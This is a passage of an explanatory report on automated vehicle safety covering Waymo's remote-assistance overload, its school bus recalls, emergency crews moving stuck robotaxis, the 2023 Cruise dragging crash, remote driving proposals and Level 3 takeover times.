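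The 11 minutes is too pessimistic in one respect. With 1,600 open requests from 1,000 cars, some cars must have sent a new request before getting an answer to the last one. If each car waits for its answer instead, the queue limits itself, because a waiting car doesn't reach the next dark signal. The average wait then settles at

W = N/m − (d + s)

where N is the number of cars, m is the number of requests the assistants can clear in a minute, d is the driving time between an answer and the car's next request, and s is the time an assistant spends on a request. With N = 1,000, m = 140, d = 5.5 minutes and s = 0.5 minutes, W is about 1.1 minutes. About 160 cars are waiting at any moment.

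The wait depends heavily on how quickly the assistants work, and a gridlocked junction is harder to assess than an empty one. If each request takes a minute, twice as long as before, m falls to 70 and the wait becomes seven times as long, at 7.8 minutes. About 545 of the 1,000 cars are then waiting, while assistants deal with another 70. The stopped cars also add to the gridlock, which can make the next request take even longer.

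In this example, 14 more assistants could keep up with 10,000 requests at 30 seconds each. They would already have to be trained and on call, since training takes far longer than a power cut lasts.

Taking 160 cars off the road would also be enough. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. This works best before the queue forms, because once the signals are dark, a car may have to cross several affected intersections on its way to park.

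Waymo's main technical remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It updated its cars' software to give them information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark signals more decisively. In the example, a drop from 10 requests an hour to 8.4 would prevent the overload.

Removing checks does little harm if they hardly ever change what a car does. But if one crossing in 500 would have gone wrong without a check, 7,000 unchecked crossings would include 14 mistakes. Waymo has not published how often an assistant's answer stopped a car from crossing when it should have waited.

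A robotaxi company cannot support a thousand cars at dark signals at once, even though a single dark signal can be well within a car's ODD. No car can detect this overload from its own sensors, because the wait for help depends on what all the other cars are doing. The company therefore needs a limit for the whole fleet, such as pausing new trips when the expected wait passes one minute. Cars also need a fallback for when no one answers. Aurora told Markey that a truck would then make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, but a car in gridlock may have nowhere to pull over.

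### Why cars drove on from stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm. Drivers behind it have to stop, and so do oncoming drivers on an undivided road, because a child may cross in front of the bus.

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened a federal investigation that October, describes the incident from a media report. NHTSA thought earlier incidents of the same kind were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

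In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to a feature meant to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo said the feature had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. A car waiting for a school bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on to clear the way.

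The software alone made this error, and it did not need an assistant's approval to drive on. The system prioritised the wrong thing, as may also have happened at the motorway roadworks in May 2026.

Waymo installed a correction in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. With it, the system would no longer prioritize getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on. Waymo filed the recall for 3,067 cars on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault.

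Austin's school district reported five incidents in November, after an earlier software update, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Some of these cars may not yet have had the final correction, which did not reach the whole fleet until 17 November. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district described a car that drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

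Waymo pointed out in its recall report that the sensors for detecting pedestrians kept working as the cars passed the buses. This reduces the danger, but the sensors can't detect a child hidden behind the front of a bus. At 32 km/h, a car covers about 9 m in the second after the child steps out.

### The wrong answer in Austin

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends improvements, has published a preliminary account of the incident that involved a remote assistant. According to its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the incident happened at about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight.

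A school bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes each way. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car heading east was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the other westbound lane.

The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed in the lane to the car's right. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. Head Topics reports that the assistant confirmed no children were present, but the NTSB's account, which quotes the question, is better evidence.

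Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were not Waymo's, so the robotaxi did no worse than the traffic around it. It had stopped before any of the others passed. Without remote assistance, it might have stayed stopped until the bus pulled in its stop arms, though the NTSB has not established this.

The NTSB has not yet said why the assistant answered "No". The passing vehicles may have made it look as if the bus was not loading. Markey's office wonders whether a slow connection delivered outdated information or whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence. A delay is unlikely to explain the answer, because the bus stood still with its arms out the whole time. A missing licence also seems an unlikely explanation, since the criticism of Waymo's licensing concerns its staff in the Philippines. Waymo judges assistants partly on how quickly they handle requests, which could encourage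 hasty answers, but there is no evidence that it did so here.

Markey's office also argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. It does, at least for this kind of advice, because the car had sent a question about whether the signals were on and could have rejected the answer "No" only by detecting that they were.

The system could still have given the answer less weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car's cameras indicate a 90% chance that the signals are on, and that assistants answer this question wrongly once in 100 times. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is

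(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%

That is too high a risk when the alternative is to wait for the bus to finish loading. A second assistant who also answered "No" would cut the risk to about 0.1%, but only if the two made their mistakes independently. Both would see the same video, so a poor camera angle could mislead them in the same way.

Waymo says it immediately withdraws an assistant's certification after a mistake and requires retraining. This corrects one person, but the next assistant may face the same question with the same pictures. A stronger safeguard would keep the car stopped until its own cameras detected the stop arms folding in, and would require more than a one-word answer to override this. The car would sometimes wait unnecessarily, for example behind a bus with a broken stop arm.

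In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, expects the NTSB to take 12 to 24 months to produce its final report.

### What the federal query can establish

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a manufacturer's fix worked. The query covers 2,895 Waymo cars, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. NHTSA says that most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished installing the fix.

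The published details of a few incidents show how little is known about who made the mistake.

| Date and place | What the Waymo car did | Remote assistant's part |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025, Atlanta | Stopped, then drove around the bus | None reported |
| 12 January 2026, Austin | Stopped, sent a question, then passed the bus | Wrongly answered "No" |
| 14 January 2026, Austin | Passed a bus on a special-needs route | Unknown |
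| 25 March 2026, Austin | Passed a bus as children boarded | Unknown |

Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports the March incident. The January 12 incident is the only one in which an assistant is publicly known to have made an error. If most of the later incidents followed wrong answers from assistants, the November correction may have worked as designed, and Waymo would need to change the questions assistants are asked or the training they receive. If the cars drove on without approval, either the correction failed or the software had another fault. NHTSA intends to identify the causes, and Waymo should be able to help, since it logs every exchange between a car and an assistant.

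The repair may have made incidents less frequent even if most of them happened after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and the query began almost 51 weeks after that. Suppose there were 100 incidents, 45 before the replacement was finished and 55 after. The average would have fallen from 5 a week to about 1, or to 3 if all 55 had happened by 25 March and the average covered only the weeks up to that date. Waymo's weekly mileage also roughly doubled between October 2025 and February 2026, so the rate per mile would have fallen further.

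Even so, the repair did not stop the incidents. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is encouraging, but a car can pass a stopped school bus without being cited. In the earliest case Waymo identified, which it found through its own monitoring, a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on before the stop arm had folded in, and nobody had issued a citation.

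School districts can count only the incidents that someone records. The Straits Times reports 19 violations in Austin and 6 in Atlanta. The bus in the January 12 incident had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, so Austin may be better at recording violations. The newspaper does not say how many of the 19 happened after the repair. Wilson (2026) claims in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* that all 19 did, but this is hard to reconcile with the incidents that led to the recall.

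Waymo has refused requests from Austin officials to keep its cars away from schools while children are arriving and leaving, according to Wilson. This restriction would be easier to apply than a flood rule because the times and places are known in advance. But it would not cover most of a bus route, since many children board near their homes.

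## Stopped vehicles that could not safely stay or go on

When neither the automated driving system nor a remote assistant can get a robotaxi moving, somebody has to go to the car. A highway patrol officer did so near Redwood City, California, in August 2025. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* reports that a fire had disrupted traffic and a Waymo car got stuck while driving around stopped vehicles. Blasting News' *Waymo, robotaxi in panne* (2026) reports that the car was on Interstate 280, using the emergency lane to pass the queue.

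Remote assistance failed, and someone had to call 911. About 30 minutes after the call, an officer drove the car to a car park, where a Waymo employee took over.

The officer's drive shows that the car still worked and had a way out. Neither account explains why the remote assistants couldn't use that route. Remote assistants can propose a path, but the automated driving system can reject it. A commentator at Stanford CIS speculated that this happened during San Francisco's power cut that December, when the cars may have had no acceptable advice to follow.

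Waymo told passengers on a help page that roadside staff would reach them "within a few minutes" if a car could not continue. The company has not disclosed how many roadside staff it has, so it is hard to judge how often they can arrive that quickly.

### Police officers and firefighters as recovery crews

TechCrunch identified at least six cases in which first responders took control of a Waymo car during an emergency and moved it out of traffic. Waymo refused to give its own count, according to Blasting News, so there may be more cases that reporters did not find.

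In the best documented case, on 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. The car was picking up a passenger nearby and stopped sideways across the road during a U-turn. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes the takeover from a bystander's video. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned a QR code on the car to contact Waymo's specialists. About 30 seconds later, he got into the driver's seat. He then took nearly a minute, while talking to Waymo, to disengage the automated driving system and drive the car into a parking garage.

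Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and police said there were no serious consequences.

This takeover was quick, but it depended on a trained officer, a working phone and someone at Waymo who answered immediately. During the San Francisco power cut, emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. The hotline was therefore slowest when crews had the most cars to move.

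A switch inside the car could let an officer take over without calling anyone. It could also let a thief drive away, so Waymo would need another way to check who was using the switch, such as a code shared only with emergency services.

SFCTA counts more than 1,500 Waymo cars that stalled in the power cut and at least 63 that someone had to retrieve by hand. The first figure is about half of Waymo's fleet across all its cities at the time, so it may be a count of stops rather than separate cars. Either way, someone had to retrieve the car in about 4% of the stalls.

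Emergency crews removed at least two of the 63 cars themselves. Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency management chief, testified that police had to help at four or more intersections, sometimes by calling Waymo or a tow truck. The cars also delayed an ambulance and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut.

City officials told the hearing that removing the cars was not their job. A Waymo representative said the company had helped train 1,000 of the city's emergency workers online, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. Bilal Mahmood, an elected city supervisor, replied that Waymo still seemed to expect emergency workers to do roadside assistance and was only offering to train them better for it. Waymo later said that emergency workers had asked to be able to move its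 cars, and that it did not want this to become the default.

An officer standing beside a stopped car should move it when an ambulance is waiting. But Waymo saves money if the police also deal with its ordinary breakdowns, which is why Stanford CIS describes this police work as a subsidy. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reports one such case, in which a woman called the police after waiting 50 minutes behind two Waymo cars at a traffic light.

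A city could accept emergency moves and charge the company whenever the company's crew took longer than a set limit, such as 15 minutes. To set a sensible limit, officials would need to know how long stopped cars usually block the road. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked roads in December.

### More blocked emergency crews in 2026

In late May 2026, a Waymo car partly blocked fire engines on their way to a burning apartment building in Dallas, according to local reports cited in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). On 4 July, several Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco's holiday traffic, and some ran out of power, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Malfunction During San Francisco July 4th* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that Waymo blamed severe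 congestion and the number of travellers, among other things. A car with an empty battery needs a tow truck, because a police officer can't drive it away.

Four days later, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. The federal regulator said cars had driven into emergency scenes and failed to respond to flares, smoke and flashing lights. It gave no figures and named no company. It promised to meet developers by the end of the month, but a week after the letter it had not opened a formal investigation, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026).

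NHTSA also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". A company can exclude a flood-prone underpass from its cars' operational design domain (ODD) on rainy days, but a fire or a shooting can happen on any street at any hour. San Francisco expects Waymo to obey emergency geofences, which are temporary boundaries around a scene. These can keep other cars away, but a car already inside when the emergency begins still has to get out.

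An automated vehicle may also have to follow an officer's hand signals. Waymo's November 2026 recall over manually directed traffic followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then temporarily hidden from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

New rules in Texas will require robotaxi companies to have emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). In September, AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* (2026) reported that an empty Waymo car blocked an Austin fire engine at a hotel driveway.

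### Stay, creep, resume or send someone

Rules for automated vehicles cover the stop in much more detail than what should happen next. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) sets out the choices that remain once a car has reached a minimal risk condition, the stable stop at the end of a minimal risk manoeuvre.

Under EU rules, a fully automated vehicle that has stopped itself for safety may resume driving only after its own checks or a human operator has confirmed that the cause is gone. An ISO standard requires a human to be involved before any vehicle resumes. In Germany, a remote operator can approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes or suggest another. Kröger and Brettin found no instructions for a car that still has the fault, or for one that can still drive but has lost a safeguard, such as its backup power supply.

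The operator can leave the car where it is, move it slowly to a better place, let it resume its trip, or send someone to it. The best choice depends partly on where the car stopped.

| Where the car stopped | What the operator has to weigh |
|---|---|
| Live motorway lane | Staying is usually unsafe. The car should resume or creep to the shoulder if it can do so without creating a greater danger. |
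| Motorway hard shoulder | Staying usually carries the least risk. Rejoining fast traffic can be more dangerous, even if the car works. |
| Lane on a city or country road | The car should move aside, but there is less urgency because traffic is slower. |
| Edge of a city or country road | The car can usually wait for a person, or resume if the cause of the stop has gone. |

The risks of moving a stopped car also depend on why it stopped. If heavy rain stopped it on a motorway shoulder and the rain has ended, the car may be fit to drive but still face a dangerous merge. If a fault stopped it in a live lane, it might swerve into the next lane on its way to the shoulder. The radio link could also fail halfway, or the car could surprise drivers who expect it to stay still.

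Kröger and Brettin give no real risk figures, but a simple calculation shows how these dangers trade off. Let h be the chance per minute that another vehicle hits the car in its lane, k the same chance on the shoulder, T the number of minutes until a crew arrives, and m the chance that the move itself causes a crash. If the chances are small and all crashes are equally bad, the car should move when

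m < (h − k)T

Suppose, using invented numbers, that on a motorway h is 0.1%, k is 0.005% and the crew needs 30 minutes to arrive. Moving is then the better choice if m is below about 2.9%. On a city street with the same wait, where h is 0.005% and k is 0.001%, m would have to be below 0.12%. A faulty car with a 1% chance of crashing during the move should therefore creep to the shoulder on the motorway but stay put in the city. If a crew could reach the motorway in 5 minutes, the limit there would fall to about 0.5%, and the car should stay put there too. An operator needs to know how soon help will arrive to choose well.

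The formula leaves out the people the stopped car delays. SAE International's definition of a minimal risk condition does too. It covers only the risk of a crash, so a car can meet it while blocking an ambulance. Near a fire, the hard shoulder may be the best place for the car to stop but also the only route for fire engines.

Pulling over in bad weather can cause similar problems. Tandon and colleagues report that several driverless cars in Austin pulled over during a storm in 2024, as designed, but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

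In two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, Kröger and Brettin worked out what an operator would have to decide. They took five reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre from a list of nearly 30 and followed each through a series of yes-or-no questions to its possible outcomes. This method is good for finding gaps in a procedure, but it can't show how common each outcome is. In some sequences, the car kept driving against traffic rules or outside its design limits, which led them to ask whether someone should monitor cars continuously from outside.

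They doubt that a remote operator will always choose correctly. The operator may go from a long quiet period to a sudden emergency, perhaps while looking after several vehicles, and relies mainly on the stranded car for information about what is wrong with it. The study covers only privately owned cars. For fleets, Kröger and Brettin add that the shoulder may not have room for several stopped vehicles.

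They also propose that a car should perhaps not drive where its minimal risk manoeuvre would leave it in an unacceptable position, even if it can handle the road. Applied strictly, this rule could exclude long bridges, tunnels and motorways without a shoulder, and a robotaxi company would lose many useful routes. A less restrictive option they mention is to let the car continue a little further to a better stopping place. That works only if the car can still drive, and after a power failure it may not be able to.

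### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Moving a stopped car can be much worse than leaving it in the road. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a robotaxi company that was itself owned mainly by General Motors. The car braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

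In the recall report it filed with NHTSA that November, Cruise said the car's collision detection software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled out of traffic when it should have stayed still. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay still after a similar crash.

Tandon and colleagues list the crash among incidents of harmful stopping behaviour. The stop itself was right, though, and the car dragged the woman only when it moved again. In the formula above, m was close to 100%, but the software did not detect that anyone was under the car. Engineers who analysed the crash for Cruise found that a side camera had captured the woman's legs, but the software had not tracked them.

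Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026, would have one every 2.5 to 25 weeks. A car that stays still after every collision will sometimes block a lane after a minor one. This seems a reasonable tradeoff if a remote assistant can quickly check that nobody is underneath the car.

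Cruise also handled the aftermath badly. Its staff played officials a video of the crash, or tried to, without telling them that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with the authorities and published the firm's report in January 2024. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that staff had intended to deceive them. Because Cruise paid for the inquiry, the criticism of its leaders is more convincing than the finding in its favour.

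California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and two days later the company halted its driverless cars nationwide. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty for incomplete crash reports to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December and redirected the work to driver assistance.

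### When the link to a remote driver fails

The stuck car in Redwood City needed only a person to drive it away, so a remote driver might have freed it without the half-hour wait. Waymo uses only remote assistance, not remote driving. However, Brettin and colleagues warn that remote driving can be unsafe in the situations where it seems most useful.

A company would typically call in a remote driver because the car had reached roadworks or weather outside the automated driving system's ODD. The remote driver depends on a radio link, which can fail because there is no phone mast nearby or the network is busy, and the company controls neither. If the link fails, the remote driver can't brake. The automated driving system may still be running, but nobody can count on it to stop the car properly outside its ODD. The car might stop safely by luck, hit a construction worker, or brake so hard that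 the vehicle behind runs into it.

Redundant links make this less likely but can't rule it out. If a link fails once in every 1,000 minutes of remote driving, a fleet that needs 500 four-minute remote drives a day will lose a link twice a day on average.

Brettin and colleagues therefore propose a separate ODD for remote operation. A person may operate the car remotely only where it could complete a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself if the link failed. Let A be the conditions in which the automated driving system can drive, R those in which a remote driver can drive over a working link, and M those in which the car can complete the manoeuvre without one. The ODD for remote driving is then

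R ∩ M

that is, the conditions that belong to both R and M. Remote driving extends the car's reach only where this set includes conditions outside A. If the automated driving system is the only thing on board that can perform the manoeuvre, M is no larger than A, and there is no extension at all.

Brettin and colleagues suggest a dedicated system whose only job is to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, so that the car can do this in more situations. In their example, a car uses a motorway with an 80 km/h limit. Its automated driving system can drive in dry weather but not in rain. A remote driver can take over in rain, because the car could still stop itself properly if the link failed. Neither can handle snow, so an authority might permit the car to use the road in summer but not in winter.

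The main question is whether engineers can build a system that stops safely where the automated driving system can't drive. Stopping is a smaller task than completing a trip because the system doesn't have to choose a route or overtake, but it still has to detect people, traffic and a suitable place to stop. If roadworks are outside the ODD because the software can't interpret cones, a system that has to stop safely among those cones will have much the same problem.

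Brettin and colleagues concede that their stopping system would be a Level 4 system, because it has no driver to fall back on. A company that wanted to use remote drivers to avoid the difficulty of Level 4 would still have to solve part of that problem.

A remotely driven car that loses its link to the driver is much harder to stop safely at high speed. Suppose the car takes half a second to detect the loss and then brakes at 3 m/s². It stops in less than 3 m from 10 km/h, and in about 93 m from 80 km/h. At the lower speed, a remote driver could keep enough clear road ahead for the car to stop in a straight line. Brettin and colleagues cite earlier researchers who proposed such a "free corridor".

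Even if the road ahead is clear, traffic from behind remains a danger. That danger may be small enough to accept for a short move at walking pace when traffic has already stopped, but it would be too great in the motorway example.

A remotely driven car would need sensors and computers that keep working without the link, and the manufacturer would have to test them in every condition it wanted to add. Keeping a full automated driving system on standby during remote driving would also use a lot of energy. But the manufacturer would not have to prove that the link almost never fails. It could manage the link through ordinary quality control and focus the safety case on equipment inside the car. Brettin and colleagues give no cost figures for this approach.

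Regulators and standards bodies already accept part of this argument. Brettin and colleagues point to a British guideline, BSI Flex 1886, that calls for vehicles to have enough self-driving capability to perform the manoeuvre when the link fails. A German regulation of 2025 requires remotely driven vehicles to have a function for this but doesn't specify its design. By contrast, an ISO standard treats the manoeuvre as part of the automated driving system rather than of a separate system.

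The proposal is a preprint with a hypothetical example. Brettin and colleagues have not built the stopping system or tried it on a road, so the argument for needing one is much stronger than the evidence that it would work. One of them works for Vay, which operates remotely driven vehicles. Vay would benefit from not having to guarantee its radio links, but it would also have to pay for the extra system.

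They allow exceptions to the proposed ODD, such as rescuing people in a natural disaster or moving a car when someone is in immediate danger. A car blocking an ambulance might qualify. The company would have to decide in advance who could authorise such a move, because a remote driver would have no time to seek approval.

Brettin and colleagues apply the same limit to remote assistance. Their objection is weaker there, because the automated driving system continues to steer and brake and can stop the car if the advice ends. But a car that can't continue without advice remains stuck until the link returns. Stanford CIS pointed out that if San Francisco's power cut had also brought down all wireless communications, Waymo's cars would have received no remote assistance. Police officers beside the cars could not have phoned Waymo either.

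## Handing control back to a driver in the seat

A driver in the car can take over without a radio link or a journey to the vehicle. But if the automated driving system has been driving for an hour, the driver may be watching a film. Drivers of Level 3 cars are allowed to do this on some motorways, provided they resume driving soon after a takeover request.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the international rules for these cars. It applies to systems that drive on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted amendments in June 2022 that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes.

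### From the takeover request to the stop

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". A planned event, such as reaching the motorway exit on the driver's route, leads to a transition demand at a point the system can calculate long beforehand. An unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck, is one that designers should expect without knowing where it will happen. The system can respond to it only after detecting it.

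When the request begins, the car must suspend any built-in screen that the driver is using for something other than driving. This stops a film playing on the car's display, but it has no effect on a phone or a book. The system must also control the wipers, demister and lights as needed, so that a driver who looks up can see the road. If the driver does nothing, the request normally escalates, perhaps from a symbol and a chime to a tug of the seat belt or a short jolt of the brakes. The system keeps driving throughout, and the driver can override it at any time.

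If the driver still doesn't respond, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. The minimum wait is usually 10 seconds from the start of the request, but after a severe failure the system may have to begin the manoeuvre without waiting for the driver. The regulation lists the hard shoulder, the slowest lane and the car's own lane among the possible stopping places, though stopping in a live lane can be dangerous.

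The regulation is still changing. In September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working party supported a British and German proposal on how manufacturers keep their safety management up to date.

At 130 km/h a car travels 36.1 m every second, or about 361 m in 10 seconds. The table adds the braking distance, assuming the car holds its speed during the request and then brakes at 4 m/s².

| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Distance to stop | Total |
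|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 202 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

A car can easily request a takeover 524 m before a planned exit, but unmapped roadworks are harder to handle. If its sensors detect them from 250 m away, a car travelling at 130 km/h will reach them in about 7 seconds unless it slows down. To stop before them, it would have to start braking immediately at 2.6 m/s², and stopping would take 14 seconds. The driver could still have the full 10 seconds to take over, but by then the car would have slowed to 36 km/h on a motorway, with faster traffic coming up behind.

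In a sudden emergency, when the car can avoid a collision only by braking at 5 m/s² or more, the system has to carry out an emergency manoeuvre itself rather than rely on a takeover request. A car travelling at 130 km/h reaches that point about 130 m from a stationary obstacle, which is less than 4 seconds from impact at that speed.

### Which Level 3 cars are on sale

Mercedes-Benz was the first carmaker to meet the UN requirements, in December 2021, and offered its Drive Pilot system in Germany from May 2022. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that German drivers could use it in dense traffic at up to 60 km/h at first and 95 km/h later. Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* reports that in the United States it worked on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). Mercedes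 left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class and EQS.

BMW introduced its Personal Pilot L3 in the 7 Series in 2024. Drivers could use it only at up to 60 km/h on motorways and other roads with a physical barrier between the carriageways (auto motor und sport, *BMW streicht Level 3 im 7er zur Modellpflege*). It did not work in roadworks, at toll plazas, in rain, or in wintry weather below 3°C (BMWBLOG, *BMW Explains Why It's Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech*, 2026). BMW dropped the option when it revised the 7 Series in spring 2026. In November it was still developing the technology (Padeanu, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, 2026).

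A third group, Stellantis, announced in February 2025 that its system was ready but shelved it before it reached the market, according to the Chinese news report *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (凤凰网, 2026).

In late 2026, none of these three companies offers a Level 3 system in the models that were supposed to establish the technology in Europe and the United States. Cars sold earlier may still have one, and the situation in China and Japan may be different.

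Mercedes and BMW attributed their decisions mainly to cost and weak demand. BMW charged €5,110 for its Level 3 option in Germany, and it charges €1,450 for the Level 2 system in its newer iX3. The Level 2 system works in more situations, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible under UN Regulation 171.

The narrow limits made Level 3 less useful but also made its handovers easier. In 10 seconds, a car travels less than half as far at 60 km/h as at 130 km/h. But once a traffic jam clears, the driver has to take over or hold up faster traffic. Mercedes is working on a successor for speeds up to 130 km/h but has not announced a date.

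### Why an average takeover time is misleading

Most evidence on takeover times comes from driving simulators, where researchers can choose when to issue a request and measure how long the driver takes to respond. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) reviews this work before examining driving on real roads.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017) prompted 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. In some runs the drivers had been monitoring the system, and in others they had been reading. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, with a long tail of slow responses. The slowest driver might have responded sooner with a reason to hurry, but a car that waited 10 seconds after the prompt would have begun its minimal risk manoeuvre more than 15 seconds before that driver took over.

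Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 129 studies and found that takeover time depends on how much time the driver has, what else the driver is doing, how the car presents the request and how urgent the situation is. An average from one experiment may therefore poorly predict takeover times on another road or during another task.

An average can also conceal how many drivers miss a deadline. Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for response times in which most people are fairly quick and a few are very slow. The share of drivers who need more than 10 seconds is

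P(T > 10) = 1 − Φ(ln(10/m) / σ)

where m is the median time, σ measures the spread and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take two invented groups of drivers, both with a median of 5 seconds. With σ = 0.3, the mean is 5.2 seconds and 1% of drivers need more than 10. With σ = 0.5, the mean is only half a second longer, at 5.7 seconds, but about 8% need more than 10.

If 10,000 cars each issued one takeover request a day, that would be the difference between about 100 automatic stops a day and about 830. A manufacturer that knew only the mean could easily underestimate how often its cars would stop on motorways.

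### Hands on the wheel and knowledge of the road

The time a driver takes to grip the wheel is also a poor measure of whether the driver has understood the traffic. Drivers can look up, grab the wheel and put a foot on the pedal almost by reflex. They then have to work out where the other vehicles are, how fast they are moving and why the system issued the takeover request.

A fast takeover can be worse than a slow one. One driver might take the wheel after two seconds, see brake lights and swerve left without having noticed a motorcycle there, while another checks the mirrors and takes control safely after six seconds. Zeeb and colleagues supported this distinction in 2015 and 2016, when they found that the quality of a takeover also depends on the driver's mental load and understanding of the situation.

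Researchers also measure what happens after the takeover, including how hard the driver brakes and how close the car comes to other cars. Hwang and colleagues (2025) published simulator data on 500 takeovers by 50 distracted drivers, covering eye movements, physiological signals, workload and driving measures. The drivers were using Level 2 assistance, not a Level 3 system.

Simulators let researchers repeat the same hazard for every driver, but nobody in them can get hurt. On real roads, drivers also often take over without being asked. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) notes that these takeovers are reportedly more common than those the system requests, although most studies examine system requests. An earlier study it reviews grouped 739 driver-initiated takeovers, from eight Cadillac and eight Tesla drivers, into normal, braking, accelerating and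 evasive takeovers.

### Takeovers in ordinary driving

Wang and Zhou collected a much larger set of real takeovers, ADAS-TO. It covers only Level 2 driver assistance, so the drivers were responsible for watching the road throughout. The results can show how a driver's response develops, but not how long someone absorbed in a film would take to respond to a takeover request.

Each recording covers the 10 seconds before the assistance disengages and the 10 seconds after. The 16,446 clips come from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models. The researchers recorded some of them around Tampa, Florida, and others came from volunteers who use openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners can add to many ordinary cars. In about two-thirds of the clips, the car's factory system was driving and the openpilot equipment only recorded it.

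People who install and share data from such equipment are probably more interested in driver assistance than most car owners, and may know its limits better. Some also contributed far more clips than others. Because every clip centers on a takeover, the collection can't include cases where a driver should have taken over but never did.

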